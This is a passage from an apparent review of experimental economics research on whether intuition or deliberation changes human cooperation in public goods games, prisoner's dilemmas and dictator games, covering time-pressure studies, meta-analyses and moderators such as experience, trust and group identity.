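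In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) put the time limit on the instruction screen, so that people had no time to think before the clock started. They had to read the instructions and choose within that short limit, and they cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Capraro and Cococcioni's design had another form of the selection problem. They excluded people who failed questions about the game, and rushed readers fail more often, so the waiting group ended up with 127 more participants than the hurried one. To test whether the missing people could overturn the result, they added 127 imaginary participants to the hurried group and raised their contributions until the effect was no longer statistically significant. This happened at about 60% of their money, while real participants gave well under half on average. People choosing at random would give 50%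 on average, so the result has a modest margin.

Time pressure may make people confused as well as intuitive, because they read in a rush. *Cooperation in Public Good Games* (Goeschl and Lohse, 2018) examines this possibility. As in Recalde and colleagues' games, random choices would push average contributions towards the middle, up from the about 40% that the waiting students gave in study 7 and down from the about 60% that participants gave in many of the laboratories in 2017. Capraro reports that time pressure led to more free riding in Goeschl and Lohse's own public goods game.

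### What people notice first

Kessler and colleagues tracked each person's choice through a full minute, which avoided setting a deadline that people could miss. Participants played ten prisoner's dilemmas and ten dictator games. In every game, they could give up $1 so that another person received an amount ranging from nothing to $10. Because the researchers could compare each person's early and later choices, they did not need to worry that the people in fast and slow groups differed.

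As the minute went on, people paid more attention to how much good their dollar would do. Kessler and colleagues ran additional versions of the experiment to test whether early choices were just more random, and they rejected that explanation.

This matters for joint payoffs because gifts in these games, unlike contributions to a doubled pot, do not always benefit the group. Giving up $1 so that someone else gets 50 cents lowers the joint payoff by 50 cents, while giving up $1 so that someone else gets $5 raises it by $4. A person who switches from the first gift to the second still gives $1, but the two people together end up with $4.50 more. Deliberation can therefore help the group even when it leaves the average amount of giving unchanged.

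Time might have this effect partly because people need it to take in the numbers. With only a few seconds, a person may see only their own payoff, or only the other person's, and choose based on that. The choice may be an ordinary decision made with incomplete information, even though it will look like an impulse.

Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, tested this idea in two preregistered studies with 304 adults in the United States and Canada. They compared pure altruism, where one person decides whether to help another, with cooperation, where the outcome depends on both people. Participants looked for different information in the two settings, especially under time pressure. The information they prioritized influenced how generously they chose, which explained why time pressure affected altruism and cooperation differently.

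In a related experiment, the researchers also controlled what people saw first. They report in a post, *Decisiveness may be making us less generous*, that people became much more generous when they had to look at the other person's outcome first and decide quickly. This suggests that hurrying doesn't just release a fixed impulse, selfish or cooperative, because the order of the information should then have made little difference.

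The explanation fits best where people have to look up the payoffs as they decide. It fits the ten-second public goods game less well, because participants read the rules before the clock starts and the decision screen shows little more than a slider. Even so, when the countdown begins, some may remember that everyone's money doubles if all contribute, while others remember that each player personally loses by contributing. The 2017 instructions stated both, one shortly after the other.

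## Emotion, mental load and the pooled results

Time limits are a crude way to control how people think. Many participants miss the limit, and others may have made up their minds before the clock starts. Researchers have therefore also asked people to write about intuition, kept their memory busy, tired them out, or told them to follow their emotions or their reason. Several teams have since pooled the results and disagree about whether any effect on cooperation remains.

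### Writing about a past decision

In study 8 of *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, participants wrote about a decision from their own lives before they played the public goods game. Some described a time when intuition had led to a good result or careful reasoning had led to a bad one, and the others described the reverse. The first group contributed more.

Nobody faced a deadline, but people could still fail to follow the instructions. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported results for 343 participants. Kvarven and colleagues, who count everyone whether or not they did the task, list 864 for the same study in *Supplemental Online Material A*, an appendix to their pooled analysis. The other 521 probably did not write what the experimenters had asked for. Leaving out so many can create a false difference, just as leaving out late participants can, because the people who give up on a paragraph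 praising careful thought may differ from those who give up on one praising intuition. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,100 participants and did not find the effect.

Capraro also criticizes the writing task for mentioning intuition and reasoning by name, because participants may work out what an intuitive person is supposed to do and then do it.

Another method is to run the game in a foreign language, which people process more slowly than their own. But Capraro notes that a foreign language seems to weaken intuition without making people more analytical. Using a foreign language is also tiring, which could work against the intended effect.

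### Memory load and tiredness

Comparing payoffs takes working memory, so experimenters can interfere with the comparison by giving people something else to remember. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) describes the usual method, in which some participants remember a seven-digit number while they decide and others remember a three-digit one. Unlike a deadline, this doesn't limit how long people can take to decide.

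Døssing, Piovesan and Wengström used memory load in a public goods game with 166 participants in 2017. Fewer people gave nothing under the heavier load, which could reflect a cooperative habit or the mistakes that distraction causes. Someone who loses track of the payoffs and picks an amount more or less at random will seldom pick exactly zero. Confusion had this effect in Recalde and colleagues' games.

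Capraro adds that memory load can only reduce deliberation, so these experiments compare people who think normally with people who think less. Some participants also fail the memory task, perhaps because they concentrated on the game instead of the number, and the experimenter then has to decide whether to count them.

Another method tires people before the game with a task that takes self-control, which should leave them less able to restrain their impulses. Capraro and Cococcioni used this method in prisoner's dilemmas, alongside the strict time limits in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, and concluded that it made people more selfish. That fits the self-control account. But psychologists disagree about whether self-control is a resource that runs out. If it isn't, a tiring task may change people's mood or patience without changing how much they deliberate.

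### Instructions to use the heart or the brain

The most direct method is to tell people how to decide. Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *Affect and prosocial behavior*, did this in an online survey of 1,828 Swedish adults. One group read that many people connect the heart with good decision-making, and was told to rely on the heart and not the brain. A second group read the same text with "heart" and "brain" swapped, and a third group read neither version. The experimenters repeated the instruction before every game.

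Participants then made six kinds of choice for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players could keep 30 kronor (about $3.40) or transfer it to the other, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players each kept or contributed 40 kronor. The other choices were trusting a partner, repaying a partner's trust, sharing money with a stranger and giving to charity. Gärtner and colleagues combined all six into one score, with zero as the sample average.

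They also asked people how they had decided, and gave them a hypothetical choice between two bowls of jellybeans, where drawing a coloured bean would win a prize. The large bowl held more coloured beans, but the small bowl gave a better chance of winning (10% rather than 9%).

| | Heart | No instruction | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relied on emotions" (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.10 | 2.69 |
| "Relied on deliberation" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.84 | 3.95 |
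| Chose the better bowl | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| Generosity score | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.11 |

People in the heart group were clearly more generous than people in the brain group. About two-thirds of the gap came from the brain instruction, which made people less generous than those who had no instruction. The heart instruction had a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Gärtner and colleagues found a significant gap between the heart and brain groups in every kind of choice except the public goods game, the game at the centre of the dispute.

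Participants may have guessed from the instructions what the experimenters expected and tried to help by doing it, which psychologists call a demand effect. In everyday speech, following your heart means being kind, while using your brain means looking after your interests and not being gullible. Gärtner and colleagues acknowledge that their request could work as a call for empathy. Time pressure gives fewer clues, because someone who has ten seconds to decide may guess that the study is about speed but cannot easily guess whether the experimenters expect people who decide quickly to give more or less.

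Participants' ratings also suggest that the instructions did more than change how hard people thought. The heart and brain groups differed by 0.84 points in how much they reported relying on emotions, but by only 0.29 in how much they reported relying on deliberation. They barely differed on whether the instructions had made them think more about their decisions. The instructions had told people how to decide, so some may have reported deciding that way just to be consistent.

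The extra generosity is still real. Each transfer in the prisoner's dilemma cost the giver 30 kronor and brought the partner 60, so a request that leads more people to transfer raises the joint payoff whatever the reason. But an effect that comes from a hint about how to behave is weak evidence of what people do by habit without one.

### First answers and second thoughts

All these methods compare one group of people with another. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) instead had the same people decide twice. Participants first chose whatever came to mind, within two to six seconds and while remembering a pattern of crosses on a grid. Then they saw the same game again and could take as long as they liked, though in four of the seven studies they had to think for at least ten seconds before answering. Either answer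 could determine what they earned.

Two of the studies used a two-player public goods game in which each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The experimenters multiplied the pot by between 1.2 and 1.9 and split it equally. With a multiplier of 1.2, each player ends with 120 points if both contribute and 100 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player ends with 60 and the other with 160. Players had six seconds to give their first answer in the first study below, and three seconds and a harder pattern to remember in the second.

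| First and final choice | Hungarian students | English speakers recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the points both times | 55.6% | 48.2% |
| Contributed both times | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| Switched from contributing to keeping | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Switched from keeping to contributing | 6.1% | 9.0% |

Most people stayed with their first answer. Across all seven studies, only 15% of the final selfish choices and 19% of the final generous ones reversed an earlier choice. Bago and colleagues conclude that selfish and generous people mostly differ in their intuitions, and that neither group usually reaches its choice by correcting a first impulse. This goes against both the social heuristics hypothesis and the self-control account, which assume that deliberation often changes people's first choice.

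When people changed their minds in these two studies, they more often became selfish than cooperative, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Contributions fell by 4.5 percentage points among the Hungarian students and by 7.2 among the online participants. Each player starts with 100 points, and each contribution adds an average of 55 points to the pair's total. If the changes were spread evenly over the different multipliers, they lowered that total by about 2.5 points per decision among the students and 4 among the online participants.

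Bago and colleagues checked whether the first answers were just guesses. In half of the games, the multiplier was above two, so contributing was best for both the player and the pair. About 86% of first answers in these games were to contribute, which is far from random. The share was much the same after people had thought (84% in one study and 87% in the other), so contributions in the ordinary games probably didn't fall because people were correcting their mistakes.

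People might also repeat their first answer to look consistent. To test this, the researchers had separate groups in the first three studies answer only once, with no time limit. Those groups' choices differed from the final choices in the main studies by no more than seven percentage points.

A harder objection is that the first answers may not have been fully intuitive. Participants read the rules at their own pace beforehand, as in the time-limit experiments, and here they also saw a worked example of the payoffs, so some may already have decided. The design shows that a few more seconds of thought rarely change a decision, but it can't rule out that people had thought about it earlier.

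The other five studies are less directly relevant to joint payoffs. Three used dictator games, in which generosity changes who gets the money but not the total. Two used the ultimatum game, in which a player can accept a share of ten points or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Bago and colleagues count rejecting an unfair offer as prosocial because the player gives up their share to punish selfishness, but each rejection destroys all ten points.

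### Pooling the experiments

If thinking changes few decisions, and changes them in both directions, single experiments will often miss the effect. A pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that used time limits and the other methods described above. In games of pure cooperation, people cooperated 17.3% more when experimenters encouraged intuition over deliberation. This is a relative increase, so if people who deliberate give 40% of their money, people who rely on intuition give about 47%. When Kvarven and colleagues compared this result with their own, they put it at about 6.1 percentage points on average.

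In games of strategic cooperation, there was no significant difference. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there is much less evidence on strategic cooperation than on pure cooperation. Of the 67 studies, 51 tested pure cooperation, with 15,850 people, and only 16 tested strategic cooperation, with roughly 2,000. If contributions vary as much as Kvarven and colleagues assume, with a standard deviation of 40 points, a sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Deliberation could therefore raise or lower strategic cooperation by two or three points without producing a significant difference in these studies.

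Kvarven and colleagues repeated the exercise four years later with 82 experiments and 29,315 people. They kept 44 of the 51 pure-cooperation experiments and added newer ones, including each of the 21 laboratories in the 2017 replication. The average difference shrank to 2.19 percentage points. It was still statistically significant, but it varied widely between methods. These are the estimates from their comparison:

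| Method | Extra cooperation under intuition, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tiring people first | 0.4 |
| Time limits | 0.6 |
| Memory load | 1.3 |
| Writing about a past decision | 1.8 |
| Other prompts | 3.2 |
| Instructions to rely on emotion | 15.5 |

Only the emotion instructions had a reliably different effect from time limits. Six experiments used them, and an early version of Gärtner and colleagues' study appears to be one of them, so the two results are not independent. If every experiment had equal weight, these six out of 82, which averaged 15.5 points, would contribute about 1.1 points, or half, of the overall average. Without them, the average fell to 1.0 point and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

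The six experiments also affected how much every other experiment counted. Kvarven and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to the next. Each experiment's weight is

1/(*s*² + *τ*²),

where *s* is the experiment's own standard error and *τ*² measures how much the true effects vary. With a standard deviation of 40 points, an experiment with 1,600 people has a standard error of about 2, and one with 180 people has a standard error of about 6. If the true effect were the same everywhere, *τ*² would be zero and the large experiment would count nine times as much as the small one. With all 82 experiments, *τ*² was 27, and the large experiment would count only twice as much. Without the six, *τ*² fell to 4.4, and the ratio would be almost five to one. So a handful of unusual results can raise the average directly, and also indirectly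 by giving small experiments more say.

With all 82 experiments included, the model estimates that the true effect lies between −8 and 12 points in about 95% of cases. Rand had taken this kind of spread as a sign that intuition strongly favours cooperation in some settings but not others. Without the six experiments, the range narrows to between −3 and 5 points, so much of the apparent variation between settings came from differences in method.

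Kvarven and colleagues think a demand effect is the most likely explanation for the results of the six experiments. They find it less plausible that emotion instructions are the only method that actually gets people to use intuition, because the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason in advance to expect this method to work and the others to fail. Neither explanation fits well with the lack of an effect in Gärtner and colleagues' public goods game, since both a hint to be kind and a true reliance on intuition should have raised contributions there too.

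### Which people and which games to count

The table below shows several versions of the pooled analysis, with all differences in percentage points. The 2016 figures are calculated from Kvarven and colleagues' comparison. The last row comes from *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019), which replies to an early draft of their paper.

| Analysis | Who counts | All experiments | Without emotion instructions |
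|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | people who followed the rules | 6.1 | – |
| The same | everyone | 4.2 | – |
| Kvarven and colleagues | everyone | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Rand | everyone | 3.1 | 1.6 |

In the game with four players and $4 each, one percentage point adds 16 cents to the joint payoff. On a base of $16 per group, the estimates therefore range from about a dollar in the top row to 16 cents for Kvarven and colleagues' smallest figure.

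Researchers disagree partly over how to treat participants who broke the rules. The main 2016 result excluded them, and including them lowers the estimate by almost a third. Rand had defended the exclusion by arguing that people who comply do not differ measurably from those who don't. Kvarven and colleagues tested this with nearly 7,000 records from a 2014 paper by Rand and others. Participants in India were 25 percentage points less likely than Americans to follow the rules and contributed 4.5 points less. Older people were slightly less likely to comply but contributed more. People who comply are therefore a selected group, though these two biases partly offset each other.

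When Kvarven and colleagues analyzed only compliant participants, they got a different result. Intuition had a significant positive effect on cooperation, even with the emotion experiments excluded. They did not trust the result because of this selection problem.

Rand argues that including participants who did not comply hides a real effect. If so, experiments with better compliance should find larger effects. *Supplemental Online Material A* reports no such trend among the time-limit experiments, but this test is weak. The estimated effect was 0.9 points lower at full compliance than at no compliance, with a standard error of 4.4, so an increase of seven points would also fit the data.

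The two sides also chose different games. Kvarven and colleagues included only one-shot games in which everyone decides at the same time. Rand also included decisions by people who moved second, after seeing their partner's move, and decisions in the last round of games with a known end. In both cases keeping the money pays best, so both meet Rand's definition of pure cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues left both out because what happened earlier could influence the choice, for example if a second player gives to return a favour.

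Rand and Kvarven and colleagues also disagreed about which time-limit experiments to include. Rand excluded those that mention the limit in the instructions, because the warning might distract people from understanding the game, while Kvarven and colleagues kept them. Most of these experiments come from Tinghög and colleagues, whose participants did keep to the limit and who found no effect. Each side was partly pooling its own work, since several of these researchers are also Kvarven's co-authors and Rand helped to run many of the experiments with positive results.

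According to Kvarven and colleagues, Rand replied that their null result came from leaving out sequential games. They responded by adding those games back in various combinations. Without the emotion experiments, the eight estimates ranged from 0.92 to 1.82 points, and all eight confidence intervals included zero. One interval ran from −0.01 to 2.11, so whether the effect counts as significant can depend on a hundredth of a point.

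By 2019 the two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Like Kvarven and colleagues, Rand included every participant and found that emotion instructions have a larger effect than the other methods, which do not differ from one another. The two sides still differed in their estimates. Rand's 1.6 points is significant (*p* = 0.009), while Kvarven and colleagues' 1.0 point is not. Judging from the published *p*-values, the confidence intervals are roughly 0.4 to 2.8 for Rand and −0.1 to 2.1 for Kvarven and colleagues, so they mostly overlap. Rand regards the result as support for the social heuristics hypothesis and Kvarven and colleagues see no compelling evidence for it, but both estimates are consistent with an effect of one or two points.

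### How large an experiment would have to be

An effect this small is almost impossible to study in one experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* percentage points between two equal groups, a researcher needs a total of about

*N* = 4 × (2.8 × 40/*δ*)²

participants, where 40 is again the standard deviation. For an effect of 1.8 points, this comes to about 15,500 people, and for one point it is about 50,200. The largest experiment in Kvarven and colleagues' collection had 2,100. They draw the consequence that any single experiment of ordinary size with a significant result has probably overestimated the effect, because only an overestimate could have reached significance.

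Experiments registered in advance leave less room for selective reporting. Pooling only those gave a difference of 0.79 points, which was not statistically significant.

The two-response studies suggest why the effect should be so small. If an experiment could stop everyone from deliberating, average cooperation would rise by the share of people who become selfish when they deliberate, minus the share who become generous. In Bago and colleagues' public goods games, that difference was 4.5 to 7.2 percentage points. But real experiments don't stop everyone from deliberating. In the 21-laboratory replication, the time limit raised the share of people who decided within ten seconds by only 27 percentage points. If deliberation matters as much there as it did in the two-response studies, the time limit should raise cooperation by about 27% of 4.5 to 7.2 points, or 1.2 to 1.9 points.

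This is close to what both pooled analyses found when they excluded the emotion instructions. The calculation is rough because ten seconds to answer is much longer than three, and the two games have different payoffs. Still, it shows that a pooled difference of one or two points is compatible with either no effect or a modest real effect on the few people who change their minds.

Rand ends by calling for new experiments that avoid the two recurring problems of participants not following the rules and not understanding the game. Better comprehension alone may not be enough, because the 2017 replication found no effect even among participants who understood the payoffs.

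### Giving and other social decisions

If intuition made people generally kinder, it should also raise giving when the recipient can't give anything back. Fromell and colleagues pooled 60 experiments of this kind, with 12,574 people in 12 countries. About two-thirds were dictator games, and in the rest people gave to a charity. The experimenters used time limits, memory load, prior effort, or prompts to rely on intuition or reasoning.

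The average effect of intuition was −0.015 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. If the amounts people give have a standard deviation of 30% of the money, that average effect is a drop in giving of less than half a percentage point. None of the four methods had a significant effect by itself.

Encouraging intuition significantly reduced giving in eight of the 60 experiments and significantly increased it in five. If it had no effect in any of them, about three should have reached significance by chance. The additional significant results might mean that intuition makes some people more generous and others less, or that researchers are more likely to report striking results. Fromell and colleagues looked for differences by type of game, size of stakes, country and several other features, and found little that explained the pattern.

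Fromell and colleagues then ran an experiment that should work whether people are selfish or generous by instinct. In either case, if intuition and deliberation conflict, settling the conflict should use up willpower. They found no sign that choosing between one's own interest and someone else's does this. The result is informative only if willpower can be used up, which psychologists dispute.

One or two points of extra cooperation are hard to distinguish from no extra giving, so the contrast between cooperation and giving is smaller than it first appears. But the social heuristics hypothesis allows for a difference. In daily life, contributing to a common pot often benefits the contributor because others contribute too. People have less reason to make a habit of giving to strangers, since they get less in return.

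In a 2024 pooled analysis that also covers honesty, reciprocity and moral dilemmas, Capraro proposes that intuition mainly serves self-preservation, moving away from the idea of a general cooperative impulse. In this account, people acting on intuition avoid harm to themselves, dislike ending up with less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so is risky.

In a public goods game, contributors end up with less than any free riders in their group. Someone who dislikes ending up behind therefore has an intuitive reason to keep the money if they expect free riders, but does not have this reason if they expect everyone to contribute. On this view, a person's first impulse should depend on what they have learned to expect from others.

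## Who cooperates by intuition, and in what settings

If people's first impulses depend on what they have learned to expect from others, hurrying may affect some people much more than others, even when the average effect is small. Suppose it makes one person in seven contribute ten percentage points more and has no effect on the rest. The average contribution then rises by about 1.4 points, which is close to the pooled estimates without the emotion instructions. Researchers have proposed several groups and settings in which the effect should be larger, including people who have never played an economic game.

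### Newcomers and regular players

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, giving in a one-shot game is a misapplied habit. People who have played many such games have had a chance to unlearn it, so hurrying people should raise contributions only among newcomers.

In study 9 of Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 paper, a writing task that favoured intuition led to more giving than one that favoured reasoning, but only among participants new to cooperation games. In study 10, fast deciders gave more than slow ones only if they trusted the people they dealt with in daily life. Rand and colleagues (2014) pooled 15 experiments with 6,910 decisions in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation*. Rand and Kraft-Todd report that contributions under time pressure fell over two years, while workers on Mechanical Turk were becoming familiar with such games. In one experiment, newcomers gave more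 when they had to hurry than when they had to wait, but the time rule made no difference to experienced players.

The experimenters did not assign participants to be experienced or new, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also found no effect among newcomers. Rand and Kraft-Todd suspect that many of these participants falsely claimed to be new because the study admitted only newcomers. That objection doesn't apply to the 21-laboratory replication, which admitted both groups and also found no effect among newcomers.

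Capraro and Cococcioni (2015), in *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments*, looked for people whose everyday habits might be uncooperative. They recruited 949 Mechanical Turk workers in India, reasoning that corruption there leaves people with little trust in strangers. Each worker had 20 cents and could transfer any part of it to a partner, who received double that amount. The table covers the 449 workers who answered all the questions about the rules correctly. Its averages for experienced players are calculated from the published figures.

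| Share of the money transferred | Told to decide within 10 seconds | Told to wait 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| New to such games | 19.8% (47 people) | 27.0% (73 people) |
| Had played before | 30.4% (156 people) | 29.2% (173 people) |

The difference between the two groups of newcomers could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). Capraro and Cococcioni count this as support for the hypothesis, because people with an uncooperative habit should keep their money whether or not they stop to think. But the same result would follow if time limits had no effect on anyone. The researchers also did not measure how much these participants trusted others.

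They also found that experienced players gave more than newcomers only under time pressure, and suggest that regular players had learned a habit of cooperating on the site. In the American data, experience seemed to remove such a habit. A theory is hard to test if it allows experience to either create or remove the habit. The evidence for the Indian pattern is also weak. Experienced players gave 10.6 points more than newcomers under time pressure and 2.2 points more after a wait. Judging from the published *p*-values, the 8.4-point gap between those figures has a standard error of about seven points.

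In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had some participants play long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperation was profitable, and others play short ones, in which it was not. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers. Those who had played the long games were more generous, but only if they tended to rely on heuristics. Because the experimenters chose who learned which habit, this is better evidence that habits carry over from one game to another than people's reports of their past experience would be.

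However, Peysakhovich and Rand used a test of reflective thinking to identify people who relied on heuristics, rather than making anyone decide more or less intuitively. In *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal object that this test measures reflection well but not intuition. A low score may mean that someone seldom stops to think, or just that they find the test's arithmetic hard.

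A habit applied in the wrong setting can help or harm other people. Someone who cooperates out of habit in a one-shot dilemma loses money, but their partner gains a larger amount. Habitual distrust in a long relationship with a willing partner may deprive both people of the gains from cooperating.

### People who understand the payoffs

Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2016) argue in *Cooperating, Fast and Slow* that time pressure should affect cooperation only among people who understand the game. A player who doesn't know that they would earn more by keeping the money has no reason to become more selfish when given time to think.

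In Bergen, Norway, 288 students played the four-player game on paper with 100 kroner each. One group had ten seconds to circle the amount they would contribute before assistants collected the sheets. The other had up to two minutes. Only 2.4% of answers were missing, so almost everyone answered within the time limit. Afterwards, the students had to name the contribution that would earn the most for the group and the one that would earn the most for themselves, and only 40% named both correctly.

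Across all students, time pressure raised contributions by just 1.9 percentage points (*p* = 0.73). The picture changed when the researchers separated students by understanding. These are average contributions for the half of the sample that saw the ordinary decision sheet, calculated from the published regression:

| | Up to two minutes | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the payoffs | 51 kroner | 72 kroner |
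| Did not understand them | 88 kroner | 76 kroner |

The other half got a sheet titled "The Dugnad", a Norwegian word for voluntary community work. Among students in that half who understood the game, time pressure raised contributions by about 7 kroner, compared with 21 in the first half. Perhaps the word gave people a reason to cooperate even after thinking, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

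The test of understanding came after the decision, which makes the table hard to interpret. Two students might both eventually work out that they earn more by keeping the money. One has two minutes, works it out before choosing, and keeps everything. The other has ten seconds, gives half, and works it out only when asked about the payoffs. Hurrying only delayed the second student's understanding, but because both students count as understanding the game, it seems to have made the second one generous.

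Strømland and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely. They argue that if time pressure worked by delaying understanding, it should have raised contributions in the whole sample, which it did not. They also point to one of the experiments pooled in 2014, in which players had to show that they understood the game before playing its 15 rounds. Time pressure raised contributions by about 23 points at the start, and the effect had almost disappeared by the last round. But the 709 decisions in that experiment came from only about 48 people.

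To check their result, the researchers reanalysed 5,363 decisions from the public goods games in the 2014 paper. Time pressure raised contributions by 4.9 points among people who understood the payoffs and by less than half a point among the rest. In three versions of a game from Tinghög and colleagues' experiments, time pressure raised cooperation among people who understood by zero to four points, but none of these effects was statistically significant.

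The 21-laboratory replication did not bear out the idea, since time pressure made no difference there even among participants who understood the game.

Misunderstanding the game had a large effect on joint payoffs. Among Bergen students who had time to think, four who did not understand the game would together end up with about 753 kroner on average, compared with 603 for four who did. Whether confusion helps depends on the game. Rand and Kraft-Todd's participants had 40 cents each. When the experimenters doubled the pot, participants who misunderstood the payoffs gave about 4 cents more than the others. When they multiplied it by six, so that giving everything was best for everyone, confused participants gave about 8 cents less. Each cent held back cost the group 5 cents, so each confused participant lowered the joint payoff by about 39 cents.

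### When giving pays the giver

In the game with the multiplier of six, time pressure changed contributions by less than a tenth of a cent, as Rand and Kraft-Todd had predicted, but this was a weak test of their prediction. The main analysis included only the 292 people who knew that giving everything would earn them the most, and they gave about 37 of their 40 cents on average. Since almost everyone was already near the maximum, time pressure could hardly have raised contributions.

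The more important claim is about the ordinary game, where Rand and Kraft-Todd expected time pressure to have an effect only among newcomers who trusted others. In that group, it raised contributions by 11.7 cents (*p* = 0.023), or 29% of the endowment. But the group was tiny. The ordinary game had 395 participants who understood the payoffs. Newcomers made up 15% of the whole study. If their share was the same in this game, there were about 60 of them, and probably no more than half had above-average trust.

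The same regression also gives an awkward result for newcomers with little trust. For them, the estimated effect of time pressure in cents is

−28.8 + 6.56 × trust,

where trust runs from 1 to 7. At a trust score of 7, time pressure raises contributions by about 17 cents, but at a score of 3 it lowers them by about 9. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts no effect for distrustful people, because they should keep their money whether or not they think. The straight line may exaggerate what happens at low trust, where there were very few people. Still, part of the evidence that trust matters comes from a pattern that the hypothesis does not predict.

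### Trust that the experimenters created

People who say they trust others may also differ from distrustful people in income, upbringing or other ways, so Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal tried to change trust directly. Participants wrote about a time when trusting someone had turned out well or badly, then played a four-player public goods game. In Colombia, 287 people were assigned either to decide within ten seconds or to wait before deciding. In the United Kingdom, 779 people were told to rely on either intuition or deliberation. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

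| Country and memory | Intuition or time pressure | Deliberation or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, trust turned out well | 67 | 69 |
| Colombia, trust turned out badly | 59 | 60 |
| United Kingdom, trust turned out well | 79 | 75 |
| United Kingdom, trust turned out badly | 70 | 70 |

Recalling a good memory raised contributions by seven or eight points in both countries, whether or not players deliberated. In the Colombian game, where each player had 8,000 pesos, that would add about 2,600 pesos to a group's joint payoff. But trust did not reliably make intuition more cooperative.

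The writing task changed trust only slightly. Colombians who wrote about a good experience rated their trust in the game at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for the others, and the difference in the United Kingdom was too small to be significant. The results are also imprecise. In the British study, trust could have added as much as 13 points to the effect of intuition, or taken away as much as 7. A lifetime of dealing with reliable people may also form habits that writing one paragraph cannot.

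### Opponents and outsiders

In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand tested whether time pressure makes people cooperate more when a game is described as a competition. All 751 participants played the same public goods game, but half read that they would "compete with 3 other opponents". Time pressure raised contributions under this wording (*p* = 0.014) and made no significant difference under the usual wording. The two effects differed significantly, and still did when Cone and Rand added 899 people from an earlier experiment. We would expect the opposite pattern if cooperative habits were strongest in familiar groups and weakest towards rivals.

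They think the competitive wording made a familiar game seem new, so regular players fell back on their everyday habits. If so, time pressure should also raise contributions among people new to the ordinary wording, but the 2,000 newcomers in the 21-laboratory replication showed no such effect. Another possibility is that the word "opponents" affects people who have time to think, because they notice that a player can earn more than the others only by keeping the money.

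*Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* (Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the strongest evidence that intuition favours cooperation even with rivals. The researchers told 1,140 Americans that a personality quiz had placed them in a team called the Eagles, which would compete against the Rattlers. Each person then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of one team or the other. The final payoffs were the same for everyone, but some people saw them described as gains, while others started with 80 cents and saw what they would lose.

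The experimenters were unusually careful with the time limits. Participants practised reading payoff tables until they got them right, and the hurried group had 15 seconds to decide instead of ten. The group that had to wait before deciding played an extra round with a time limit afterwards. The experimenters excluded anyone in either group who exceeded the limit, and these exclusions came to about 2%. A third group received no instruction about time. The table shows how many people cooperated.

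| Partner and wording | Under 15 seconds | No instruction | At least 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own team, gains | 69% | 68% | 62% |
| Rival team, gains | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| Own team, losses | 58% | 52% | 47% |
| Rival team, losses | 62% | 49% | 35% |

Overall, 63% cooperated under time pressure, 57% without an instruction and 49% after a wait. The 14-point gap between the first and last groups was highly significant, but the difference between the group without an instruction and either of the others could be due to chance. So Everett and colleagues cannot say with confidence whether hurrying made people more cooperative or waiting made them less so, though they lean towards the second explanation.

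People also cooperated more with their own team than with rivals (60% against 53%). Time pressure appeared to have its largest effect, 27 points, with rivals in the losses version, but the study was too small to show that the effect differed between versions. Everett and colleagues also deceived their participants. Everyone was an Eagle, and everyone received the same 70-cent bonus whatever they chose. Anyone who suspected this could cooperate at no cost.

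Isler, Yilmaz and Maule (2021), in *Religion, parochialism and intuitive cooperation*, used existing groups and real payments. They recruited 1,280 practising Christians and paired each with another Christian, an atheist, or someone whose beliefs they did not know. Players could give any part of their money to their partner, who received double the amount. They had to either decide within 10 seconds or wait 20 seconds, and just over 80% kept to the rule.

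Christians gave slightly more to fellow Christians than to atheists, and the time rule had no significant effect in the planned analysis. When the researchers combined all three kinds of pairing and accounted for experience and understanding, people who waited gave 6.4% more than people who hurried (*p* = 0.028). Among the 713 who understood the payoffs, the difference was 12.6%, in the opposite direction from the Bergen result. Among the 948 who had never played a prisoner's dilemma in an experiment, it was 5.0%, which was not significant on its own.

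Isler, Yilmaz and Maule call for a new study to confirm these additional results, since they had not planned the tests in advance. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experience or confusion had hidden a cooperative first impulse. Removing experienced or confused players should have revealed that impulse, but in each case the people who waited still gave more.

### Giving to a common good or leaving it alone

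Donating blood adds to a shared resource, whereas taking antibiotics only when necessary preserves one that already exists. People might have different habits for each, since donating blood takes generosity and limiting antibiotic use takes restraint.

Isler and colleagues compared two versions of a game with the same payoffs. In the ordinary version, each of four players starts with ten tokens and chooses how many to contribute to a shared pot. In the maintenance version, the pot already holds 40 tokens and each player chooses how many to withdraw, up to ten. A player who withdraws four tokens ends up in the same position as one who contributes six.

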